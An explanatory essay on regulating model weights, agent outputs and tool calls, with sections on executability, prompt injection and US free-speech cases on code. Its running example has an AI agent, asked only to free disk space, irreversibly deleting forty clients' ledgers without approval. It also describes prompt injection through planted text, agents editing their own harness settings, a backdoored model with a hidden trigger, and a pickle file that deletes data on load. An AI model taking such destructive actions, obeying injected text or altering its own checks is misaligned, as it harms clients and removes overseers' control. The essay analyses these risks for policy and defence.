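# Regulating model weights, agent outputs and tool calls as products, data or actions

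## What model weights, outputs and tool calls are

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. An output is whatever the model generates in response to an input, such as prose, code or the answer to a sum. A tool call is an output in a fixed format that other software can read as an instruction, for example to send an email or delete a file.

Most of the rules that now apply to model weights, outputs and tool calls were written to govern goods that companies make and sell, information that people keep and pass on, or acts that people perform. An AI system can resemble any of these at different stages of a task. It is first a file of numbers on a disk, then a running program. It then produces text, and it may end up deleting a company's records. Which rules apply, and to whom, depends on the stage, so it helps to follow a single task from start to finish.

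### One task, from file to deletion

Suppose an accounting firm rents storage from a cloud company and uses an AI agent to manage its servers. The setup is standard. The model inside the agent belongs to an AI company, the provider, which runs it in its own data centre and sells access over the internet. The firm is the deployer because it put the agent to use and set its permissions. An employee types, "The disk is nearly full. Free up some space."

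Before that message arrives, the model is a set of files on the provider's disks. Nearly all the bytes in them are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the parameters that record how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills about a terabyte. The weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and it cannot run them alone. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what else a user needs: the tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces; a full account of the model's architecture; and enough code to run the model on any input. The provider holds all of this and could prevent every later step by not loading the files.

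"Model" is a looser term than "weights". Bengio and colleagues define a model as a computer program that processes inputs, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has nearly the same definition. Weights fit that definition well only when combined with architecture and code, which matters when a statute contains the word "software" or "program".

When the employee's message reaches the data centre, the model begins inference, which means computing outputs from an input using weights already fixed by training. The provider's inference code has copied the weights into the memory of specialised chips, so a running process now exists alongside the file. The code splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns them into lists of numbers and multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer. The result is a probability for every token in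 the vocabulary. The model computes the function P(next token | all tokens so far), in which the weights are constants. The code picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

The model's input contains the employee's two sentences, the firm's standing instructions and a list of available tools, here *list_volumes* and *delete_volume*, each with a description and a format for its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that such descriptions go into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the user's words. The provider has most of the power to intervene at this stage. It can close the firm's account, filter inputs and outputs, or shut the process down, while the firm can stop sending messages.

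The first output is a call to *list_volumes*. The firm's software runs it and adds the result to the text, which now shows a large storage volume that no server has touched for months. The next output, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_0417",
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "arguments": { "volume_id": "vol-archive-2019" }
}
```

This tool call is a string that the model generated token by token, as it would any other text. It contains the name of a tool, the argument, and an identifier that will link the result to the request, but no password. By itself, the string does not affect the volume. OpenAI calls a tool call "a special kind of response", and Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The provider has generated the string and the firm has received it, but either could still have thrown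 it away.

A harness is the software around a model that reads its tool calls, carries them out with some set of permissions and returns the results. Here it runs on the firm's own server. It reads the string, finds *delete_volume* among its functions, fetches the access key that the firm stored when it set up the agent, and sends the cloud company a deletion request in the firm's name. The cloud company's software confirms that the key is valid and deletes the volume, which held the 2019 ledgers of forty clients. The harness then returns the result to the model, inference runs once more, and the employee reads a message saying that 400 gigabytes are free.

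A tool call is an output until a harness carries it out. *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, an Aalto University course for programmers, calls the gap between output and execution the "execution boundary". It counts this boundary among the main safeguards in such systems, because ordinary code can check whether a call is valid before it runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) adds a step in between, separating model output, agent decision and agent action. In the accounting firm's case, nothing that anyone would call a decision happened between the string and the deletion, because the firm had configured no check there.

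The harness could have stopped the deletion. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes two ways a harness can restrict an agent. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach. A permission model sorts the actions inside that limit into those that run automatically, those that need a person's approval and those that the harness refuses. The firm's sandbox worked, since the agent touched only the firm's own storage, but its permission model let deletions run automatically. The cloud company could also have blocked the deletion if it locked important volumes. If it keeps deleted volumes for a few days, the ledgers can be recovered during that period, but after that the firm will need a copy held elsewhere.

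Sometimes the provider runs the harness instead of the customer. Anthropic's customers execute most tools themselves, but Anthropic runs web searches and sandboxed code on its own servers, and the customer usually sees the request only after the work is complete. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a similar server-side mode on its Bedrock service. In these cases the same company generates the string and acts on it, so the customer cannot step in between.

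### Harness and agent

An agent consists of a model, a harness, tools and permissions, and it pursues a task over many steps. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, the model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. Commercial products often bundle the parts under similar names. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

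The harness affects how well an agent works, sometimes greatly. Gertler and colleagues describe two comparisons in which a model scored higher in a different harness without being retrained. On a test of 50 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The gap is only about five tasks, so the sixfold ratio may be unreliable. On a different programming benchmark, GPT-4 went from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a later, better one.

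Engineers do not fully agree on what counts as a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for an agent harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what text the model receives; and at least one control that works even if the model does not follow instructions. The last condition makes sense as engineering advice but would be odd in a legal definition, because a loop with no controls can delete the volume just the same, and its owner could then argue that no harness was involved.

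### Open weights and hosted access

The accounting firm had hosted access, which means that it sent text over the internet and received text back. It never had the weights. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download and run, whether or not it also publishes the training data and code. People often call such models "open source", though that term usually implies that more than the weights has been released. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are published. After publication, the developer can no longer decide who gets access, monitor what they do or roll back a bad release.

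If the firm had downloaded an open model and run it on its own machines, the same task would have looked like this:

| What exists | Who could stop it with hosted access | Who could stop it with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, a file | The provider, which holds the only authorised copies | Each holder, for its own copy; nobody for all copies |
| Inference, a running process | The provider; the firm by sending nothing | The firm |
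| The tool call, a string | The provider with a filter, then the firm | The firm |
| Execution by the harness, a request with a key | The firm, then the cloud company | The firm, then the cloud company |
| The deletion, a change in the world | The cloud company, if it keeps deleted volumes for a time | The cloud company, if it keeps deleted volumes for a time |

Whether the weights are open changes the upper rows but not the lower ones. The difference between the two columns matters a great deal to a government worried about who can obtain a dangerous capability. It matters much less to the clients whose ledgers are missing, except that with open weights the provider had no filter in place that might have caught the tool call.

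For the upper rows, Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove an open model's safeguards by training it further, and that a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Open release also lets a firm keep confidential files on its own premises, which hosted access does not. Some developers attach licence conditions to their weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, but if a user breaks those conditions, the developer can go to court but cannot switch the model off.

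In practice the two arrangements overlap. Running the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and some expertise, so a small firm may well rent access to one from a third company. That company then has the same control over the running process as the provider in the first column, but the file remains in circulation.

### Product, data, action, and their two rivals

In liability law, a product is a thing whose maker can be liable for harm from its defects without proof of fault. If the handle of a new kettle snaps and the owner is scalded, the maker may have to pay even if it ran a careful factory. Data is recorded information, such as a table of rainfall figures, and the rules about it mostly concern who may hold, copy, see or transfer it. An action is something a person or company does and has to answer for. If a removal man throws out the wrong boxes, a court will ask how careful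 he was and who told him to do it.

Two other categories, services and speech, often compete with these. A service is work that one party does for another, such as preparing a tax return. A client who sues over a badly prepared return normally has to show carelessness. Speech is expression that one person addresses to others, such as a newspaper column urging readers to sell their shares. Many legal systems protect speech, and in the United States the First Amendment sharply limits how the government may regulate it.

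Each of the five categories fits some part of the disk-space task. The stored weights resemble data, though a developer who publishes them may claim that doing so is speech. The agent that the firm bought resembles a product, and the hosted access behind it resembles a service. The deletion was surely an action, but it is hard to say whose, because the employee asked only for space, the firm set the permissions, and the provider's model produced the string that caused the deletion.

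### What the controls attach to

Export rules are one of three main controls that governments can apply along this chain. They require an identifiable item and a transfer, either across a border or to a foreign person. Copying a file of weights to a server abroad easily meets that description, but hosted access does not, because a foreign customer can use the model for years without the file moving.

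Liability requires a loss, a responsible party, and a defect or careless act that connects the two. The loss here is clear, but the clients could blame the provider, the accounting firm, the cloud company or whoever wrote the harness, and each of these could blame another.

Safety testing requires that what people later use is the same as what was tested. A given version of the weights does not change, but a harness may. Gertler and colleagues note that harnesses change between releases, between runs, and even during a run, where agents edit their own tools and settings. Suppose a tester examined the accounting firm's agent on Monday, when deletions still needed a person's approval, and someone then switched the approval off. The tester would have learned little about the agent that ran on Tuesday.

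## How executable things differ from inert information

A thing is executable if it can make a given machine do something without a person first understanding it and deciding to act. Inert information has effects only through people who understand it and choose what to do. For example, a printed guide to clearing disk space and a script that clears it may contain the same steps, but the guide frees no space until someone reads and follows it. The definition has to name a machine because the same file may run on one and be useless on another, and this dependence on the machine causes most of the difficulty with the definition.

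### One memory for instructions and data

In a machine built for a single job, the instructions are part of the hardware. *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a 1946 report to the US Army by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, proposes a machine that can carry out any computation. Such a machine needs somewhere to store changeable instructions, which the report calls orders. The report starts with separate memories for numbers and orders, then merges them. If engineers write the orders as numbers, one memory can hold both, provided that "the machine can in some fashion distinguish a number from an order".

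A number in the memory can serve as an order or a quantity, and nothing in the number itself shows which. A component called the control takes the contents of place *n*, carries them out as an order, and moves on to place *n* + 1. Suppose place 40 holds 2107, where 21 is the code for "add" and 07 refers to place 7. When the control reaches place 40, the machine adds whatever is in place 7, but when another order uses the contents of place 40 as a quantity, the machine calculates with the number 2,107. Burks and colleagues relied on this because they wanted orders that could write a computed result into another order, so that one sequence of orders could work through many sets of figures.

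An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. The processor executes the interpreter, which reads both the other program and that program's input as data. A Python script therefore works as a program only on a machine with a Python interpreter, and is otherwise a text document.

A workable distinction between executable things and inert information has to depend on whether an interpreter already exists, who has it, and how much the behaviour changes when someone swaps the file but leaves the interpreter alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* recounts that the philosopher Peter Suber held in 1988 that any definite pattern can be a program, because someone can always devise rules for reading it as one. By that reasoning, a brick wall is executable and the distinction collapses. But if an engineer built a device that scanned a particular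 wall and played chess, the device would supply the chess-playing ability, and a different wall would not make it do anything else useful. By contrast, replacing one Python script with another can take the same interpreter from sorting invoices to playing chess.

### Programs as text and as machines

Philosophers of computing speak of the dual nature of programs, because a programmer can edit a program as text and a machine can run the copy on its disk. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry considers whether the two are related like a plan and the actions that follow from it. The comparison does not quite work, because people talk about the text and the copy as two forms of one program, but nobody thinks of a plan to go for a walk and the walk that way. The philosopher Timothy Colburn answers that software has a medium of description, the language, and a medium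 of execution, the circuits, and that only the physical copy has effects, not the symbols themselves.

In *A New View of Intellectual Property and Software* (1996), Davis, Samuelson and colleagues argued from this duality that copyright in a program's text fails to protect much of what the buyer pays for. The paper, which condenses an argument they had made in *A Manifesto Concerning the Legal Protection of Computer Programs* (1994), calls software "a machine whose medium of construction happens to be text". People buy a program for its behaviour and usually get no readable source code. Text and behaviour are also only loosely connected. A programmer can reorder a program's subroutines (self-contained blocks of code) without changing what it does, and two people can write quite different texts that behave alike.

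Ginsburg (1994), in *Four Reasons and a Paradox*, replied that copyright already protects some behaviour, in programs and in other works, and that deciding how much to protect is a problem throughout copyright law. Her reply weakens the claim that software is uniquely ill-suited to copyright, but it does not address the point about text and behaviour. That point matters to any regulator, because a rule that identifies a dangerous program by its text will miss a rewritten copy.

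### Readers, judgment and effects

One can distinguish executable things from inert information by who the intended reader is, how much human judgment comes between the thing and its effect, or what the thing can do once it runs.

Hersey disagreed with a US commission that recommended copyright for programs. In his 1978 minority opinion, *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*, he gave the most weight to the intended reader, arguing that finished programs "are addressed to machines". He wrote, "Printed instructions explain how to do something; programs are able to do it." He compared a program to a cam, a shaped machine part that can guide a drill in, back out to clear the chips, and in again. An engineer first writes those movements down as instructions, but nobody calls the finished cam a literary work.

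| | Intended reader | Human judgment before the effect | What it can do once it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | A cook | A lot, at nearly every step | Produce a meal |
| Source code | Programmers, and the software that translates or runs it | Little after someone starts it | Anything the machine's permissions allow |
| Compiled code | A processor | Little after someone starts it | Anything the machine's permissions allow |
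| 3D-printer file | Design software and a printer | Some, in preparing the printer and finishing the part | Produce a solid object |
| DNA sequence | Researchers, if it is in a database | A lot, in making the molecule and putting it into a cell | Make the cell produce a protein, among other things |

Source code is a problem for any test based on readers because both people and machines read it. In *What Is Copyrightable in Software?*, Duan (2026) sorts the contents of source code by audience. Comments, spacing, certain variable names and the order of some blocks help people and make no difference to the machine. This works well for the parts of a file, but the file as a whole still runs. In 1980, Congress sided with the majority of Hersey's commission. *Text, Speech, Machine* (2012) interprets the majority's position as accepting machines as an audience for writing. A natural DNA sequence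 has no author, so it has no intended reader.

How much human judgment something requires comes closest to defining "executable". A recipe counts as inert because a cook has to interpret steps such as "season to taste", and the philosopher Robin Hill, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, excludes recipes from algorithms for much this reason. But the amount of judgment depends on the equipment. A 3D-printer file often starts as a description of a shape, which software converts into movement commands much like those of Hersey's cam. A hobbyist then loads the plastic and starts the job, whereas an automated factory may need nobody to do either. If a kitchen robot could follow a recipe, the same text would become executable. The older Stanford entry describes the same shift in software, where "today's specification languages frequently become tomorrow's programming languages".

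Something's possible effects help in judging how much is at stake, but they do not determine whether it is executable. A compiled program that prints the date is executable but harmless. A gene record in a database is inert, yet it could be used to produce insulin or a toxin after some weeks of laboratory work.

### A file of numbers that fixes behaviour

Weights fit the formula U(p, x) closely. The inference code is the interpreter U, the weights take the place of the program p, and the prompt is the input x. Weights stored on a disk execute nothing. They also do not contain steps in the usual sense, because the inference code performs much the same kinds of multiplication whatever the numbers are. One could fairly compare them to a tax table that payroll software loads, which contains no commands but affects every payslip.

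Replacing a model's weights changes more than replacing an ordinary data file. A new tax table alters one line of the payslip. New weights in the same inference code can turn a model that writes legal letters into one that writes malware, and random numbers would make it produce gibberish. The weights file contains nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another of the same design. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) calls trained weights "a new data modality", meaning a kind of data that researchers can study like images or text, but adds that they "describe the learners of data".

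Recent experiments give further evidence that weights resemble ordinary programs. Researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, can write the weights of small neural networks directly in a single reply. Goworek, Hickey and O'Reilly (2026) repeated the work in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and examined a network that Astra had written to play the video game Breakout. Two models independently translated the network into Python, and the Python code chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. A law that regulated the Python code as software but exempted the network's weights as data would be hard to defend.

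It is uncertain how far this extends. Astra's networks averaged 50% at classifying handwritten digits, a task for which there was no program to translate, compared with 82% for a simple classifier fitted to the data. Frontier models get their weights from training, and most of what those weights do probably can't be written as a short program either.

Weights are at least as loosely connected to behaviour as program text is. Take a small network that computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ is a function that acts on each hidden unit separately. Reordering the hidden units with a permutation matrix P gives new tables, PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ. The file is different, but for every input

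W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

This is similar to the reordered subroutines that Davis and colleagues described, and a rule that identified a model by its exact weight values would have the same weakness.

Almost nothing in a weights file is written for people to read. By Duan's method of sorting, only the layer names and a few notes might count as communication. Models can read weights to some extent. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), researchers printed weights as text for Anthropic's Claude to edit, and a parser turned the edited numbers back into a network, ignoring any prose around them. In tests by Goworek and colleagues, Astra succeeded in all 10 runs at picking out a small language model that had a hidden bad behaviour from its original training, but it never found the trigger or described the behaviour. To find out what a large model does, people still mostly have to run it.

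No human judgment intervenes between loading the weights and getting an output. People may exercise a great deal of judgment before the output has any effect in the world, or none, as at the accounting firm.

### Files that run code when they load

Some weights files can run code as well as store numbers. Many Python developers have saved models with pickle, a general format for storing objects. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the object, and those steps can call other code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker inserts a command before the model's contents that deletes every file on the machine. The command runs as soon as a developer loads the file. Earlier research cited in the study found that the problem was widespread on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

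The safetensors format removes this risk by leaving out the steps. Each file has a header that lists the shape and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading software only reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, so the file has no place for code that runs on loading, whereas a pickle file can be a program whatever model it contains. But the model in a safetensors file may still generate a call to *delete_volume* at the wrong moment. A scan for hidden code could catch the command in the pickle file but would find nothing wrong with the numbers.

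### Are weights software?

Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, faced this question because the main section of its archive accepts only free software, which must include source code. In Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), the developer Mo Zhou proposed that a model under a free licence should not qualify as free software if it came without its original training data or training program. Zhou later withdrew the proposal.

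After the withdrawal, a reader of LWN, a Linux news site, asked what makes weights different from the other non-software files in an operating system. In *Back to basics*, LWN editor jzb (2025) answered that people use a model to accomplish a task, while an audio file or a PDF is merely content. A transcription program gives very different results depending on which model it loads, and someone could train that model to leave out certain words. jzb thought some fonts might fall in between, and another reader linked to a font that is also a language model.

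People on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, argued about what counts as a model's source code. Free-software projects usually define source as the preferred form for making modifications. One participant, with about 25 years in Debian, objected that the preferred form depends on the modification. This participant could not afford to retrain even a fairly small model and so preferred the weights for adapting it, but thought the training data, or a good description of it, would be more useful for understanding the model.

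From 2004 to 2008, Debian's members had argued over a similar question about firmware, the low-level code inside hardware devices. In some cases they concluded that the binary file was itself the preferred form. The Initiative's draft definition required "data information", a description full enough for a skilled person to recreate an equivalent system. A defender of the draft pointed out that EU copyright exceptions let developers copy works for training but not republish them.

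None of these positions requires weights to be inert. Compiled code is software but not source code, and Zhou's proposal treated weights in much the same way, as something that works but comes without the materials needed to rebuild it. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) concerned the use of language models in the project. Members voted that August to allow AI-assisted contributions, as Prakash reported for the news site It's FOSS. That decision was about programmers' tools and did not change the status of weights.

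### Text that works as a command

An operating system can mark a region of memory as non-executable, and the processor then will not run its contents as instructions. This is one way to meet the condition that Burks and colleagues set in 1946 for storing numbers and instructions in the same memory, which was that the machine could distinguish between them. Current language models have no equally reliable way to mark text as data.

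The accounting firm's agent received its standing instructions, the employee's request and the results of *list_volumes* as one stretch of text. The inference code used the same table to turn every token into a list of numbers, and in each layer earlier tokens then influenced later ones. Nothing in this arithmetic ensures that only the firm's own words can act as instructions. Because training makes a model likely to follow requests, a sentence that looks like a request can change the output wherever it appears. If the description of a storage volume had read "obsolete, delete first", the model might well have generated the deletion call, even though the firm's software supplied that description as data.

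When an attacker plants such text, security researchers call it prompt injection. Developers try to prevent it by labelling the source of each piece of text and training models to follow the labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the labels as useful but says they "do not create a hard security boundary".

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent all text in the same way and have no enforced separation between commands and data. The proof has three parts. Once trusted and untrusted text share a representation, the model cannot reliably determine where a token came from. Untrusted text also enters the calculations that determine what the model does next. Finally, a finite amount of training cannot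 guarantee the right response to the infinitely many ways of expressing the same command. The result rules out only perfect prevention and does not establish how often attacks succeed.

A design that separates instructions from data might do better, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats that separation as an open research problem, including how to define it precisely. It also warns that separation would not be enough, because data can steer an agent without containing any instruction. For example, if the record had given a false date for the volume's last use, an agent that ignored every stray command could still have deleted the ledgers.

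### Executable on which machine, and with what permissions

Whether something is executable depends on the machine someone has to run it, and is a matter of degree. The same sentence is inert in an accountant's inbox but loosely and unreliably executable in the input of an agent that can delete files. A compiled program usually does the same thing each time, whereas a sentence in a prompt only makes an action more likely. A terabyte of weights is close to inert for a person with only a laptop, but becomes executable if that person rents a cluster of specialised chips.

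Law can deal with matters of degree. Drink-driving rules, for example, set a limit on blood alcohol, though this depends on a reliable way to measure it. For executable things, a regulator could look at how widely the necessary interpreter is available, how many human steps remain before the effect, and what permissions the machine has. Existing rules vary in how far they allow for differences of degree. The EU's product liability directive draws a line between software and information, while the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, weighs several factors when deciding whether code is speech.

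Under a relational test, a file's status may depend on facts about the recipient that the sender does not know. This problem is more serious for web pages than for model weights. A developer who publishes weights can expect most people who download them to load them into standard inference code, since weights have few other uses. The author of a web page usually does not know whether an agent will read it, or what that agent can delete. The company that connected the agent to the web and gave it an access key is much more likely to know.

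## Whether publishing code or weights is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. If publishing weights is speech, as publishing a book is, any American rule that restricts it has to survive a court's review, and judges are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before publishing. Legislators can restrict it about as freely as they restrict ordinary products if it is more like shipping a machine part.

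Programmers read source code as well as run it, so whether a file is executable does not determine whether publishing it is protected speech. American lawyers distinguish coverage from protection. The First Amendment covers an activity if a court has to examine the government's reasons for restricting it, and protects the activity if those reasons prove inadequate. It covers a political rally, for example, but a city may still stop the organisers from using loudspeakers at three in the morning. A court can therefore accept that code is speech and still uphold a restriction on publishing it.

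### Encryption programs and a DVD program

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence for either, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs.

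The government replied that it was regulating only what the code could do. The judges rejected the idea that "one drop" of function removes the protection expression would otherwise have. They pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not let officials license speech. But their ruling was narrow, giving no opinion on compiled code, and they thought much software was surely not expressive. They also objected to the licensing system because it set no deadline for a decision once officials had referred an application to the President, and allowed no appeal to a court.

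Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code a tool for building an encryption machine and quoting the 1994 manifesto by Davis, Samuelson and colleagues in support. He wrote that most people who obtain such code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing the code. Later in 1999 the court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place, and the court dismissed the appeal in April 2000 (Post 2000). The opinion is not binding precedent, though judges still cite it.

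The same regulations applied to Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed chapter that contained such code, but he would have needed a licence to export an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They said that the code's function matters at a later step, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate. They accepted that national security could be such a reason, but returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether the regulations, which the government had just amended, were valid.

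In the Second Circuit case *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs in both source and compiled form. According to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the judges in Corley's case sorted code by its audience. Under their approach, a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech, but what a program communicates to its user sometimes is. The First Amendment also covers code that one programmer passes to another, whether source or compiled, because the recipient can learn from it. Corley still lost because the federal law banned his program for its ability to unlock DVDs, which the judges found was not speech.

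### Kerr's padlock

In 2000 the law professor Orin Kerr objected to the reasoning in *Junger*. He argued that if code is speech because it is a good way to convey ideas about itself, then so is everything else. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, quotes Kerr's example of someone who has designed a new padlock and can best explain how it works by letting another person take one apart. By the same logic, robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but no court would treat a robbery as speech for that reason.

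Kerr's objection defeats any argument that relies only on what code *could* communicate. It does not rebut the evidence in *Bernstein*, where cryptographers gave statements about how they used source code in their scientific work; locksmiths rarely use padlocks to communicate with each other. A court that accepts Kerr's point therefore has to find out how people use a particular file, and the law has since taken roughly this approach.

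### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, the State Department ordered the company to take the Liberator files down in 2013 because it considered posting them an unlicensed export. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let the files go back online while the case continued, but left open whether they were speech. Its main reason was that nobody could recall the files once they were out, so only a mistake in the company's favour would be permanent. The same argument applies to weights, which a developer also cannot withdraw once they are published. The government settled in 2018, and a State Department spokesman later confirmed that the Justice Department had expected to lose on First Amendment grounds.

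That November, New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law. Their complaint described a mix of design files, printer-ready files, PDFs, and plain-text notes on assembly and firearms law. They argued that all computer code is speech and that their files were in any case "information", which the Supreme Court had called speech.

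On February 12, 2026, three judges of the Third Circuit unanimously rejected both arguments. They agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that anyone who claims coverage must show that the particular use the law restricts communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". They rejected the comparison with musical scores because a score has no purely functional use. They repeated Kerr's bank robbery example and added that a law against distributing ransomware does not automatically violate the programmers' freedom of expression.

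The argument about information relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that stopped pharmacies from selling data about doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. The Court had remarked that creating and sharing information is speech. The Third Circuit judges replied that the outcome had not depended on this remark, because the Court had assumed that the data was a mere commodity and had objected that the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. The judges also thought code resembled aeronautical charts, which courts have compared to compasses.

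The appeals court then listed five factors for deciding whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, but did not apply them to the gun files because the complaint contained too little information. The plaintiffs had not specified which formats were design files and which were ready to print, how people used them, or what ideas they conveyed. They claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, which the judges dismissed as a bare assertion. The judges could not rule out that the files "concerning" the Liberator contained a history of the pistol, which New Jersey's law does not restrict. The trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add detail and they had declined, so the appeals court upheld the dismissal.

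The decision therefore leaves open whether the First Amendment covers gun files, and another publisher with a fuller complaint might do better. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if they can show that the code is expressive.

The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to hear the case. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that judges should consider what code does only after deciding whether the First Amendment covers it, as in *Junger*, and that the new test requires people to supply expert-level technical detail before a court will consider the government's reasons. It also notes that a federal trial judge in Florida adopted the five factors two weeks after the decision and denied a publisher temporary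 relief for lack of facts.

According to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The Court requested a response on September 24, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. By early December the Court had not decided whether to hear the case. The petition also asks the Court to settle a dispute between the Texas and New Jersey courts over where the case belongs, so the Court could take the case without reaching the question about code. The appeals courts disagree about *Junger*, but the complaint lacks a clear description of the files, which gives the justices a reason to wait for a case that includes one.

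### Training code, weights and a research paper

The five factors give fairly clear answers for a research paper and for the code that trains a model. Published weights are harder.

| Factor | Training code | Published weights | Research paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Source code, usually in Python | Tables of numbers, with names for the layers | Prose, equations and charts |
| Use in context | Engineers read it, change it and run it | Most recipients run them; some researchers analyse them | People read it |
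| Who communicates, and with whom | Programmers with each other and with machines | Mostly a developer with machines; sometimes researchers with each other | Researchers with readers |
| Purpose | To train a model, and often to show others how | Usually to make a model work | To report a method or finding |
| What it communicates | A method | Little that anyone can read directly | An argument and its evidence |

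A court would hardly need the factors for the paper. Training code resembles the source code in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, especially when researchers publish it to explain a method. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. However, their argument about weights relies partly on a misreading of *Bernstein*. They compare weights to compiled code and say the judges refused to protect compiled code, but the judges expressly left that question open. The comparison itself may still be a good one.

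Whether weights are protected could vary from one upload to another, because the Third Circuit asks about the particular use that a law restricts. Suppose a company posts a trillion-parameter model for businesses to run, and a doctoral student posts a tiny network with a hidden fault, alongside a paper, so that other researchers can test whether their methods detect it. The student's upload is much closer to Snuffle, Bernstein's encryption program. The code he submitted lacked an essential component and could not encrypt anything, but it showed other cryptographers how his idea worked.

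The judges did not explain how to weigh the factors or how much expressive use is enough. Read literally, "purely functional" is a strict standard, and a file might not meet it if researchers use the file for even a modest amount of real communication. A licensing rule for all published weights would cover both uploads, and would be harder to defend than a rule that exempted small research models.

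### Rozenshtein's argument against protecting weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, set out the fullest case against a general right to publish weights almost two years before the Third Circuit ruled. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The First Amendment covers code only when people use it as they use other forms of communication, and its expressive role outweighs its functional one.
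2. People mainly use weights to make machines perform inference, and do not generally use them to express ideas to each other.
3. Weights are billions of numbers, and even an expert cannot understand them without running the model or analysing it by computer.
4. Courts therefore have no reason to presume that the First Amendment covers the distribution of weights.

The claim that expression must outweigh function is stricter than any of the appeals decisions. The judges in *Junger* did not weigh the two against each other when deciding whether code was covered, and the Third Circuit excluded only purely functional code. Under either approach, a file that people mostly run but sometimes use to communicate could be covered. The weaker rule may be enough for Rozenshtein's argument to apply to the company, but he needs the stricter one for it to apply to the doctoral student as well.

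His claim about how people use weights is right about most downloads, but some researchers study weights directly, as Goworek and colleagues did with the Breakout network. Kerr's objection applies to much of this work. Biologists learn from laboratory mice, but the breeder who ships the mice is not speaking to the biologists. The reply succeeds only if someone uses the weights to tell other people something, as the student does. Following *Junger* can lead to awkward results. The First Amendment would cover the Python translation of the Breakout network, because programmers can read it, but might not cover the weights, even though the two play alike.

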